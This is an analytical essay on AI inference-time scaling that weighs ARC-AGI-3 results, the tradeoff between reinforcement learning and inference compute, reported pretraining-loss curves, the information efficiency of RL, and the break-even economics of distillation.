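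ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games that come without instructions, so an agent must discover the rules and the goal by playing. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 per cent on the 55 games and cost more than $10,000 to test. A few months later, GPT-6 Astra scored far higher. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its results at every effort level with two harnesses, the software that supports the model. From one move to the next, the standard harness preserves only the notes the model selects, while the provider's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

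| Effort | Standard harness: score | Total cost | Provider's harness: score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Here more reasoning usually made the whole test cheaper. The cost of a game depends on how many moves the agent makes and how long it reasons before each one, and an agent that works out the rules early needs fewer moves. Poetiq explained its own result similarly, saying that GPT-5.2's higher setting was probably cheaper per task because the model reached correct answers sooner. The effort setting therefore doesn't determine the cost, and raising it can make a test cheaper or more expensive. With the standard harness,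 even the score fell when the setting was raised from none to low.

The harness mattered more than the effort setting. At max effort, preserving the reasoning raised the score by 36 points and cut the cost by a third. When the model solved a game with both harnesses at the same effort level, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens in total with the provider's harness. With the standard harness, the model has to work out again whatever it didn't write in its notes.

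### Differences between tasks, models and runs

The gains differ a good deal on tests other than ARC-AGI. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, a 2025 Microsoft Research study by Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, compared four conventional models with five reasoning models on eight tasks and averaged five runs of each. The table compares GPT-4o, a conventional model, with the best reasoning model on six of the tasks.

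| Test | GPT-4o | Best reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Logic constraints (3SAT) | 13.0% | 96.1% (o3-mini) |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 7.3% | 78.0% (o3-mini) |
| Calendar planning | 27.9% | 88.5% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Shortest route between points | 10.2% | 56.4% (o3-mini) |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 48.1% | 77.7% (o3-mini) |
| Reading a described map | 66.4% | 83.8% (o1) |

These models differ in more than how long they reason, so the gains in the table include any gain from better training. If a perfect checker picks the best of five answers, GPT-4o reaches 74.2 per cent on GPQA, almost level with o3-mini's single attempt, but only 35.1 per cent on the logic problems. GPQA is multiple choice, so five attempts have a good chance of including the right option. A logic problem with many linked constraints has a huge number of possible answers, and there a longer chain of reasoning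 solves problems that repeated attempts don't.

Balachandran and colleagues found that the advantage of reasoning models shrank as problems became more complex. On GPQA, the reasoning models spent more tokens on chemistry and biology questions but did worse on them.

Token counts did not reliably predict accuracy across models. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within three points of each other, but R1 used at least five times as many tokens. The count also varied widely when one model answered the same question repeatedly, even if every answer was correct. Someone who pays by the token therefore can't predict what a question will cost from its last run, and a comparison of two models based on one run each may mostly reflect chance. Accuracy also varied between runs, and the worst of five was typically 10 to 20 per cent below the average.

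### Longer answers that are more often wrong

Long reasoning often means that a model is struggling with a question. Prucs and colleagues found that 97 per cent of the models they studied used more compute on the questions they got wrong than on those they got right. Models reason longer on hard questions and get more of them wrong, so longer answers would be wrong more often even if every extra token helped. The finding doesn't show that cutting an answer short would improve it, but it does mean that wrong answers use a disproportionate share of compute.

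Stronger evidence comes from tasks on which accuracy falls when researchers lengthen the reasoning. McFadyen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gema and colleagues that found this on problems as simple as counting objects in a question padded with irrelevant details. The longer a model reasoned, the more likely it was to bring those details into its answer.

Errors also accumulate in long calculations. Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, gave DeepSeek models of different sizes arithmetic and algorithmic problems of controlled length. For a model of a given size, the chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially as the problems grew. A constant chance of error at each step would produce this pattern. A model that gets 99 per cent of its steps right and never corrects a mistake finishes 100 steps correctly 37 per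 cent of the time and 500 steps less than 1 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent accuracy per step, the figures are 90 and 61 per cent. Extra tokens help here only if the model uses them to find its mistakes.

Larger models in the family could solve longer problems, though each increase in size added less. They needed about as many tokens for a problem as smaller ones did, and each token takes more compute on a larger model, so they used more compute per correct answer. The result may not apply to other families. DeepSeek made all these models by distillation, training them on text generated by its larger model R1, so they may have copied the same style of reasoning at the same length.

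### Beyond the lengths used in training

A model learns to use long reasoning during reinforcement learning, and the lengths it was trained on may limit what it can use later. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for Forethought, distinguishes models that stop improving near the most compute they used per task in training from models that keep improving beyond it. He calls the ability to keep improving compute extrapolation. Without it, a model trained on chains of up to 100,000 tokens would do no better with a budget of a million tokens. Tillman thinks that o1 and R1 had this limit and that AI companies have begun to overcome it only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields.

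The measure starts from N, a level of compute per task chosen so that 99 per cent of the training compute went to tasks that each used less than N. This keeps a few unusually long training tasks from distorting it. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope is the fraction p of the expected gain that the model achieves beyond N. If the curve fitted below N predicts 12 more points for a tenfold increase in compute beyond N and the model gains 6, p is 0.5.

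Companies don't publish how much compute they use on each training task, so outsiders can't measure N and the evidence is indirect. On FrontierMath the oldest models levelled off before the newer ones, which fits Tillman's account but would also happen if companies had trained the newer models on longer tasks. Published curves may also miss a later bend, because, as Ord notes, they usually stop before the limits of modern context windows, which reach a million tokens in GPT-5.6 Sol. Past those limits a model has to work from summaries of its own reasoning.

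### More tokens and more time

People also do better with more time, so a model's gains from longer reasoning need to be compared with theirs. Ord asks whether an AI benefits as much from ten times as many tokens as a person does from ten times as long on the task.

Time horizons allow a rough answer. They measure a task by how long it takes a skilled person, so by definition a person with ten times as long can finish tasks ten times as long. AISI estimated the length of hacking task that the best models complete 80 per cent of the time. Increasing the budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, raised that length from about 2 hours to about 14. If the relation is a power law, its exponent is about 0.65, and with ten times as many tokens the models could complete tasks 4.5 times as long. Going from 14 hours to 140 would take about 35 times as many tokens, or 1.7 billion.

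By this measure, models gain less from extra tokens than people do from extra time. The fewest tokens any agent used to solve a task give a more favourable picture, because they grew in proportion to human time or more slowly. Reliability probably explains most of the difference between the two measures. The shortest successful run out of many shows how many tokens a task needs when everything goes well, but succeeding four times in five also takes tokens for detours, checks and recovery from mistakes.

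*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, an essay from early 2026, argues that one should expect a roughly linear link between time horizon and compute, since bigger jobs take more work. In its examples, a software project needs at least as many tokens as a concise version of the code, whereas a maths problem with a numerical answer could in principle need only one. If a model uses ten times as many tokens on a job ten times as long, its cost relative to a person's is unchanged. Returns are diminishing only if token use grows faster than the length of the job.

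Extra reasoning can substitute for a larger model, within limits. Prucs and colleagues found that some models with 1 to 8 billion parameters matched models with more than 30 billion by reasoning for longer, while using less compute in total. But on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, Astra at max effort cost about two and a half times as much as Opus 4.8 and scored about 40 times as high. Opus 4.8 would have been unlikely to close that gap by playing for longer.

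Open problems in mathematics are the hardest case for this comparison, because nobody knows how long they would take a person. Mathematicians had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for decades without solving it, so OpenAI's solution can't be measured in human hours. A successful proof also shows only that one budget was enough, not what the smallest sufficient budget was or how often the same effort would fail. Mathematics does have one advantage for long reasoning, because an agent can check a lemma before building on it. Tillman expects the highest ceilings in fields like this, where incremental progress is easy to recognise.

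Scientific research offers much less of that feedback. The trade magazine R&D World described a test in which agents with budgets of $3,000 spent six days writing research papers. They reviewed the literature, wrote code and ran experiments competently, but kept pursuing weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers' comments. The papers received grades of "reject" and "strong reject".

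## Whether future gains must be paid for at every use

Longer reasoning costs money on every answer, while a better-trained model costs its developer once. In October 2025 Ord argued that training was running out of ways to turn extra compute into capability, and that most further gains would have to come from using more inference on each task. His argument has three premises:

- Companies have stopped getting gains by scaling up pretraining.
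- RL is a weak replacement. Ten times as much RL compute helps only as much as three times as much inference, and 10,000 times as much RL helps only as much as 100 times as much inference.
- RL compute has grown until it rivals pretraining compute, so companies can no longer scale it almost for free.

If all three hold, inference is the only kind of compute that a company can still afford to multiply, and the company pays for it again with every use. But the argument covers only compute. Better algorithms or data could still improve models without raising the cost of an answer, and much of the later evidence concerns this possibility.

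### Reading a rate off OpenAI's charts

The estimate for RL comes mainly from two charts that OpenAI published when it announced o1. They plot accuracy on AIME, a competition maths test, one against RL training compute and the other against inference compute per question. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but Ord worked out that each covers a factor of about 100. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20 to about 80 per cent, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33 to about 66 per cent. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so RL compute must grow by about twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain, or 10,000 times instead of 100.

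A second chart, from the launch of o3, used a different version of AIME. It shows o1 over a thousandfold increase in RL compute and o3 over a further tenfold increase, as accuracy rose from about 26 to 88 per cent.

The figure of 10,000 is a round number. The table shows how much RL compute each chart implies is needed to go from 20 to 80 per cent, first if the line is straight and then if it is part of an S-shaped (logistic) curve.

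| Chart | Observed climb | Increase in RL compute | Needed for 20 to 80%, straight line | Needed, S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 33 to 66% | 100× | 4,300× | 11,000× |
| o3 | 26 to 88% | 10,000× | 7,400× | 4,500× |

The four answers are within a factor of three of each other, with Ord's near the top. The o3 figures are harder to interpret than they look, because the last tenfold step also includes any other improvements OpenAI made between the two models.

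Ord found the same rate by comparing finished models. OpenAI's charts of performance against tokens show that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same performance, and o3 had about ten times as much RL training. On the software test SWE-bench and on GPQA Diamond, o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same performance. This second comparison is weaker evidence because Ord had no published figure for GPT-5's RL compute, and could say only that the gap would fit another tenfold increase.

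Comparisons between released models also overstate the gains from RL, because they include every other improvement made in the meantime. Correcting this error would strengthen Ord's case.

### Where the first reasoning gains came from

Earlier the same month, Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, had tried to split the gain from the first reasoning models into a part from RL and a part from longer chains of thought. He compared Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its base model. Sonnet 3.7's accuracy plotted against the logarithm of tokens forms a nearly straight line, which Ord extended back to the number of tokens Sonnet 3.5 used. The distance from Sonnet 3.5's score up to the line is the gain from RL at equal inference, and the rise along the line from that point is the gain from longer chains of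 thought.

| Test | Gain from RL at equal tokens | Gain from longer chains | Longer chains' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest useful chains were about 30 times as long as the older model's. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had attributed about half of the reasoning model's gain to RL and half to longer chains. They credited RL with everything the model gained with its thinking mode off, but even in that mode its chains were about twice as long as the older model's.

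The older model could not have gained 28 points on MATH simply by writing 30 times as much, because RL taught its successor to use chains that long. The split between RL and longer chains does, however, reflect how their costs differ. By Ord's estimate, RL added about 1 per cent to the cost of training these first models, whereas using the longest chains multiplies the cost of an answer by 30.

### Pretraining loss since early 2026

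The premise about pretraining has held up least well. In November 2026, Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models, reported as log-perplexity, as part of a proposal that AI companies use this measure to set common limits on the pace of development. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase.

The table gives some of them, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

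| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | |

A loss of 0.904 means that the model gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 40 per cent over the text. At a loss of 0.761, the average is about 47 per cent.

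*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the data, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The evidence for the break comes from a handful of models, and 机器之心 gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 4 to 10 times.

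So Ord was right about OpenAI when he wrote, but his claim was out of date within months. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from later training and from reasoning. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the recent part of the curve as showing no plateau.

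The stall was also partly specific to OpenAI. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, while Anthropic, xAI and especially Google made significant gains by scaling up pretraining.

### A delayed catch-up

How much we can infer about the future from the new figures depends on why the loss suddenly fell. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was catching up, having failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model codenamed Spud, from about the time of the drop, as the combined result of two years of research. gw estimates that about five or six months separated Spud and GPT-6.2, enough time for one or more larger training runs of three to four months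 each. gw does not claim to know that this is what happened, but thinks other explanations should have to be more convincing to replace it.

If the account is right, neither of METR's slopes is a good forecast, because the first is too low due to the company's failing runs and the second counts the backlog. The loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 in November 2026. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news. Falling from the unreleased model's 0.732 to 0.70 would take about nine months at the average rate and ten weeks at the recent one. Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, which would make even the faster rate too slow.

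Anthropic's record helps distinguish between the two readings because the company did not have the same two-year gap. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

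By 机器之心's figures, Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 0.279 in June 2024. The next two Sonnets, up to February 2025, did not improve on that. Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026. Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, later reached 0.237, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.225. The loss fell by about 0.027 a year up to mid-2024, 0.016 a year from then to April 2026, and 0.043 a year from April to the November model. Anthropic's pretraining progress has therefore sped up, but much less than OpenAI's, as one would expect if much of OpenAI's jump was catch-up.

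Part of OpenAI's curve may also come from how it measured the loss. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Ord suspects an artefact, though the blog's author doubts it, and that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small. OpenAI also switched to a new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new one has a larger vocabulary with longer tokens, which are harder to guess. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, real progress around 2024 would look like a flat line.

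Ord also objected that OpenAI measured the loss on code, which recent models see more of in training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested this indirectly by calculating open-weight models' losses on web text, code and a mixture of other material. The choice of text made little difference to how well loss predicted capability, which weakens the objection but can't settle whether it holds for OpenAI's private data.

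### What the lower loss cost

A gain from pretraining can still raise the price of every answer if it comes from a bigger model, but a gain from better algorithms or data need not. OpenAI's chart plots the fall against dates. Raschka would like to see it plotted against training FLOPs instead, which would show how much of the fall came from compute.

Under the 2020 scaling law, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so reducing loss from 0.904 to 0.761 takes about 31 times as much compute, or the equivalent in better methods. This estimate is rough because the exponent came from small models and web text.

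Much of Anthropic's progress seems to have come from better methods. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train, in many cases far less. 机器之心 reports his statement along with Kaplan's explanation that algorithmic progress has become the main source of capability gains. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOPs in one run, but he adds that experiments, synthetic data and RL still need enormous amounts of compute.

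These numbers also cast doubt on outside estimates of model size. The LessWrong estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOPs for the largest models of 2026 is at least 13 times what Anthropic says it used for most of its models, though the largest could be exceptions.

Ord's conclusion depends on more compute being the only way to get better models. But if a company lowers its pretraining loss through better methods, its model improves without users paying for the improvement again at every use.

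### Gains that do not show up in the loss

The loss figures support Ord on another point. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores are 127, 142.5 and 149. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan as saying that loss usually gives a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound.

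Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to RL. The scores alone aren't enough to establish this, because o3 also writes far longer chains of thought than GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that more inference compute, heavier RL and reasoning tokens all arrived within a few months. The 22-point gain combines the effects of RL and longer reasoning, which Ord tried to separate using Sonnet 3.7.

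Ivanov measured how large such gains are among open-weight models. He fitted the capability scores of 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, to the base model's loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 per cent of the pace came from something other than lower loss, with a confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. The rest came with better pretraining, which had supposedly stalled during this period.

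Ivanov is unsure whether his result carries over to the closed frontier models. The result also doesn't separate the effect of RL from that of longer reasoning, so the half of the gain that remains at fixed loss may itself depend largely on extra compute at every use.

### The returns to RL

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, accepts much of his argument. It agrees that adding inference is usually more efficient than adding RL for tasks that a model can already solve with enough inference. It also suggests that Ord understates the value of inference, since he mostly counts longer reasoning and leaves out methods such as making many attempts and choosing the best.

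Its main objection to the factor of 10,000 is that the estimate rests on little data. Ord had to estimate slopes from a few points on charts without numbers, and such slopes often depend on details that outsiders can't see. Better methods can also change the slope. In a 2025 study of RL scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute produced more than twice as much improvement with a training recipe called ScaleRL as with GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, on comparable tests.

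A doubled slope would close the gap in Ord's comparison, because a tenfold increase in RL compute would then improve performance as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. But Epoch AI notes that the experiments used far less compute than o1 and o3. Also, a recipe twice as good as GRPO would double Ord's rate only if OpenAI's 2024 method was about as good as GRPO, which nobody outside the company can check. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of its costs, and that its RL has become much more efficient since.

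Whether RL could ever deliver another large jump depends on the slope. Ord notes that each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute, which he equates with 1,000 times as much inference. If RL compute gives half the return of inference compute per tenfold increase, it has to grow by the square of 1,000, or a millionfold, to match one such step. Jones's measurements in Hex give an inference equivalent of 225 times, and the table shows what both figures imply.

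| Inference equivalent of 100× pretraining | RL needed at Ord's slope | RL needed at twice that slope |
|---|---|---|
| 225× (Jones) | about 50,000× | 225× |
| 1,000× (Ord) | 1,000,000× | 1,000× |

By Ord's calculation, a millionfold increase over the training of xAI's Grok 4 would use about five years of the world's electricity. At Jones's rate, the figure is still about three months. With the doubled slope, RL compute would have to grow by a factor in the hundreds, which is expensive but of the same order as the earlier pretraining steps. The case against expecting large gains from RL therefore depends much more on RL's slope than on the exchange rate between training and inference.

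Progress since reasoning models appeared offers a rough test of whether their gains were a one-off. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, with fairly steady growth before and after each change. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic's change came later simply because large-scale RL reached it later. If so, RL combined with long reasoning raised the rate of progress at both companies and kept it up. A one-off gain from a low starting point would have faded, at least at OpenAI, which has had longer to use it up. The data are sparse, however, and OpenAI's new pretraining gains could be hiding any fading.

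The gains also depend on what the RL covers. Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine learning tasks, without outside tools. One possible reason is that recent RL has not focused on that setting. Much of the RL effort since o3 has gone into new domains, and the slope on a maths test does not measure what a company gains when a model becomes competent in them.

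Epoch AI agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning (RL) makes new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer chains of thought and more tool calls, and it sees little sign that RL fits more reasoning into a single forward pass. It cites evidence that single-pass reasoning is improving exponentially, but apparently for reasons other than RL. A model that can do in one pass the reasoning that used to take a paragraph needs fewer tokens, though if the improvement requires a larger model, each token takes more compute.

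According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized in a research note of 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. This could explain why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while the capability indexes did not. METR says the note was reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

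### How much of training is RL

Scaling up RL took little compute at first because it started from almost nothing. The table assumes that RL compute begins at 1 per cent of pretraining compute and grows tenfold at each step. Ord uses the first of these steps to illustrate the move from o1 to o3. The last column shows how much lifetime inference a developer must expect for the step to save as much compute as it uses, if ten times as much RL lets the model match its old performance with about a third of the tokens.

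| RL compute, as a share of pretraining | Total training compute rises by | Worthwhile if lifetime inference exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 1.09× | 0.13 × pretraining |
| 10% to 100% | 1.8× | 1.3 × pretraining |
| 100% to 1,000% | 5.5× | 13 × pretraining |

A popular model gets enough use to easily justify the first step and probably the second. The third would need more inference than most models are likely to perform. Widely used models tend to use similar amounts of compute for training and inference, so at Ord's rate the economics of RL change abruptly around the point where RL compute equals pretraining compute.

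There is little published evidence that companies have reached this point. Ord relies on a chart from the launch video of Grok 4 in July 2025, which suggested that xAI had used about as much compute on RL as on pretraining. He did not think that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had quite reached that level by October 2025, and he expected one more cheap tenfold increase beyond GPT-5. AI companies keep these figures confidential, and a bar chart from a product launch is weak evidence even about xAI.

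If the 10^26 FLOPs McCandlish disclosed include RL as well as pretraining, they limit how much RL a Claude model could have had. Ord put the pretraining of models in the o3 generation at about 10^25 FLOPs. A Claude model with that much pretraining could have had at most nine times as much RL, so its RL compute could not have grown tenfold several more times after matching its pretraining compute. Yet Anthropic's best released model scores 179.4 on the company's capability index, against 140.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. Either RL improved capability much more per FLOP than Ord's rate allows, or the gains came from other sources such as better pretraining and longer reasoning.

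Kaplan clearly expects RL to remain useful. According to 机器之心, one of his objections to a cap on pretraining loss is that companies would respond by applying very heavy RL to smaller, cheaper base models. That strategy would make little sense if RL had already hit its limit.

### The best split if Ord's rate is right

Even if RL does return half as much as inference per tenfold increase, Ord's conclusion is too strong. The formula for dividing a budget says that spending on each kind of compute should be proportional to the gain from a given percentage increase in it. Hold pretraining fixed, and call RL compute R, inference compute per query I and the number of queries Q. Performance then rises with

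½ log R + log I

and the total is cheapest when

R / (QI) = ½

Lifetime inference should therefore use twice as much compute as RL. If a developer increases both in this proportion, a third of the gain comes from RL, which needs the extra compute only once, and two thirds comes from inference, which needs it every time the model is used.

Heavier use of a model justifies spending more on RL. If the expected number of queries grows tenfold and performance stays the same, it is cheapest to use 4.6 times as much RL compute and cut the inference per query by a little over half. If a company has already used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, some additional RL is worth buying whenever lifetime inference exceeds twice the pretraining compute, though a full tenfold increase in RL is worth buying only when lifetime inference exceeds 13 times the pretraining compute. At the steeper slope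 measured for ScaleRL, the best split between RL and inference would be even.

The formula treats RL and inference as separate contributions, which favors Ord's argument in one respect. If RL also lets a model make productive use of longer reasoning, as Tillman suspects, then each increases the gains from the other, and the extra tokens would stop helping if a developer cut back on RL.

The premise about pretraining affects the result most. At Ord's own exchange rates, a tenfold increase in pretraining compute is worth about a 32-fold increase in inference compute or a 1,000-fold increase in RL compute. At those rates, a developer free to scale all three should put half its compute into pretraining, a third into inference and a sixth into RL.

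## Inference spent on training and on self-improvement

Before releasing a model, developers use inference to generate RL rollouts, write training examples for other models, and run agents that do research on the next model. They pay for this inference once, and every later use of the improved model benefits.

### Reinforcement learning as inference

A rollout on a maths problem may be 10,000 tokens long. For a model with N parameters, generating the rollout takes about 2N FLOPs per token and learning from it takes about 6N. If the training program learns from every rollout once, generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOPs. If it discards half of the rollouts, for instance because every attempt at a problem failed and there is no success to reinforce, generation accounts for 40 per cent.

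Generation takes a larger share of chip time than of computation because it runs at a lower percentage of the chip's peak speed. Sardana and colleagues assumed 50 per cent of peak for learning and 1 per cent for generation. At those speeds, generation takes 94 per cent of chip time. If larger batches raise the generation speed to 10 per cent of peak, the share is still 63 per cent. Techniques that make inference cheaper therefore also make RL cheaper.

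### How much a rollout teaches

RL produces very little feedback from all this compute. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares the information a model can receive in pretraining and in RL. In pretraining, a model can learn at most about 16 bits from one token of text, which is the information needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. This falls to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is, and to about 3 once it can predict well from context. In RL with a pass-or-fail check, a whole rollout provides at most one bit.

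| Stage of training | Tokens processed per signal | Most the model can learn per token |
|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | 1 | about 3 bits |
| RL on competition maths | more than 10,000 | 0.0001 bits |
| RL on tasks that take a person over an hour | about 1,000,000 | 0.000001 bits |

Ord based the second row on the length of DeepSeek R1's reasoning, and the third on a guess about how much o3 wrote in METR's tests. He estimates that, overall, training yields 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour.

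A rollout yields a full bit of information only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 90 per cent success rate the average is 0.47 bits, and at 99 per cent it is 0.08, because the outcome is easier to predict. Training a model to be highly reliable at something it already does well is therefore especially slow.

Ord's 3 bits per token may be too high for some text. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 on OpenAI's own code equals 1.3 bits per token, though this difference hardly matters next to a gap of 30,000 times or more. More seriously, these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a model may retain much less. Ord checked his pretraining figure against GPT-4, which by his numbers had about 3 × 10^13 bits of storage in its parameters and 10^13 training tokens, or room for 3 bits per token. But the result depends on the ratio of text to parameters. The same calculation for Liquid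 AI's 350-million-parameter model, trained on 28 trillion tokens, gives room for about 0.0004 bits per token, so a heavily overtrained model must discard almost everything its text could teach it.

Ord himself raises two more objections. Graded rewards for partial success could carry more than one bit, although he doubts that a model could use more than a few. Bits also differ in value, since knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty discussion-board comment seldom is.

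A low information rate alone also can't explain why RL compute has to grow so much faster than pretraining compute for the same gain. If RL needed 10,000 times as much compute at every stage, its curve would be further to the right on a logarithmic axis but have the same slope. For the slope to be shallower, the model has to learn less per FLOP as training goes on. Longer rollouts could have this effect. If their length grows in proportion to the number already done, total compute grows as the square of the number of rollouts, so ten times as much compute brings only 3.2 times as many bits, which would halve the slope. At the exchange rates Ord uses elsewhere, RL's slope is about a third of pretraining's, so longer rollouts would explain only part of the difference.

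RL has nevertheless worked well, and Ord's best guess is that RL teaches narrow skills deeply while pretraining teaches a little of everything. DeepMind's early game-playing agents, for example, became superhuman at Go but could not play noughts and crosses. If he is right, newer models should surprise their makers less often with abilities nobody trained for.

### Turning a cost per use into a fixed cost

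RL rollouts are one way to get a lasting gain from inference. Another is distillation, in which a developer generates good answers once and trains a model to give them directly. Distillation is worthwhile if people then ask the model enough questions.

Suppose the expensive method makes k attempts at a question and uses a check to select one. The developer runs it on M questions and trains the same model on the M selected answers, so that afterwards it needs one attempt. Let one attempt of L tokens cost 2NL FLOPs, and ignore the compute for checking. Then:

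- Producing the examples costs M × k × 2NL.
- Training on them once costs M × 6NL.
- Each later answer saves (k − 1) × 2NL.

Dividing the first two by the third gives the break-even number of later answers:

M × (k + 3) / (k − 1)

The break-even point is 1.06 times the number of training examples with 64 attempts per question, 2.3 times with four attempts, and five times with two. If the developer instead uses a single attempt by a large model to train one a tenth of its size, the break-even point is 1.4 times the number of examples. The cost of the method largely cancels out, because a more expensive method raises both the cost of the examples and the saving on each later answer.

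DeepSeek trained a set of smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. If each example had taken 64 attempts to produce, the training would break even after about 850,000 answers. At 10,000 tokens each, that is roughly two hours of the traffic that Altman once reported for OpenAI. For a question that nobody will ask again, such as an open mathematical problem, the upfront compute is never recovered, so the developer has to run the inference on the question itself.

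The calculation assumes that the trained model does as well in one attempt as the compute-intensive method did. It also assumes that later questions resemble the M examples, which is reasonable for school maths but not for research.

A competitor can also buy the examples. At Gemini 4 Argon's price of $10 per million output tokens, 800,000 answers of 10,000 tokens would cost about $80,000. Providers hide most reasoning tokens, so the buyer can imitate only the conclusions. Anthropic's terms of service forbid using Claude to develop competing models, according to a system card quoted by Willison (2026).

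### From AlphaGo Zero to reasoning models

After distillation, the developer can apply the compute-intensive method to the improved model and train on the better answers it produces. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way in 2017, combining a network with tree search, as Jones later did for Hex. The search simulated 1,600 continuations before each move, and DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choice and the winner of the game. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, calls the general pattern iterated distillation and amplification.

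Almost all of the compute used to train AlphaGo Zero went on inference. In three days, it played 4.9 million games against itself. At roughly 200 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move, that is up to 1.6 trillion runs of the network. DeepMind trained the network on 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, which took as much arithmetic as about 4 billion runs. Playing the games therefore used perhaps more than 300 times as much compute as learning from them.

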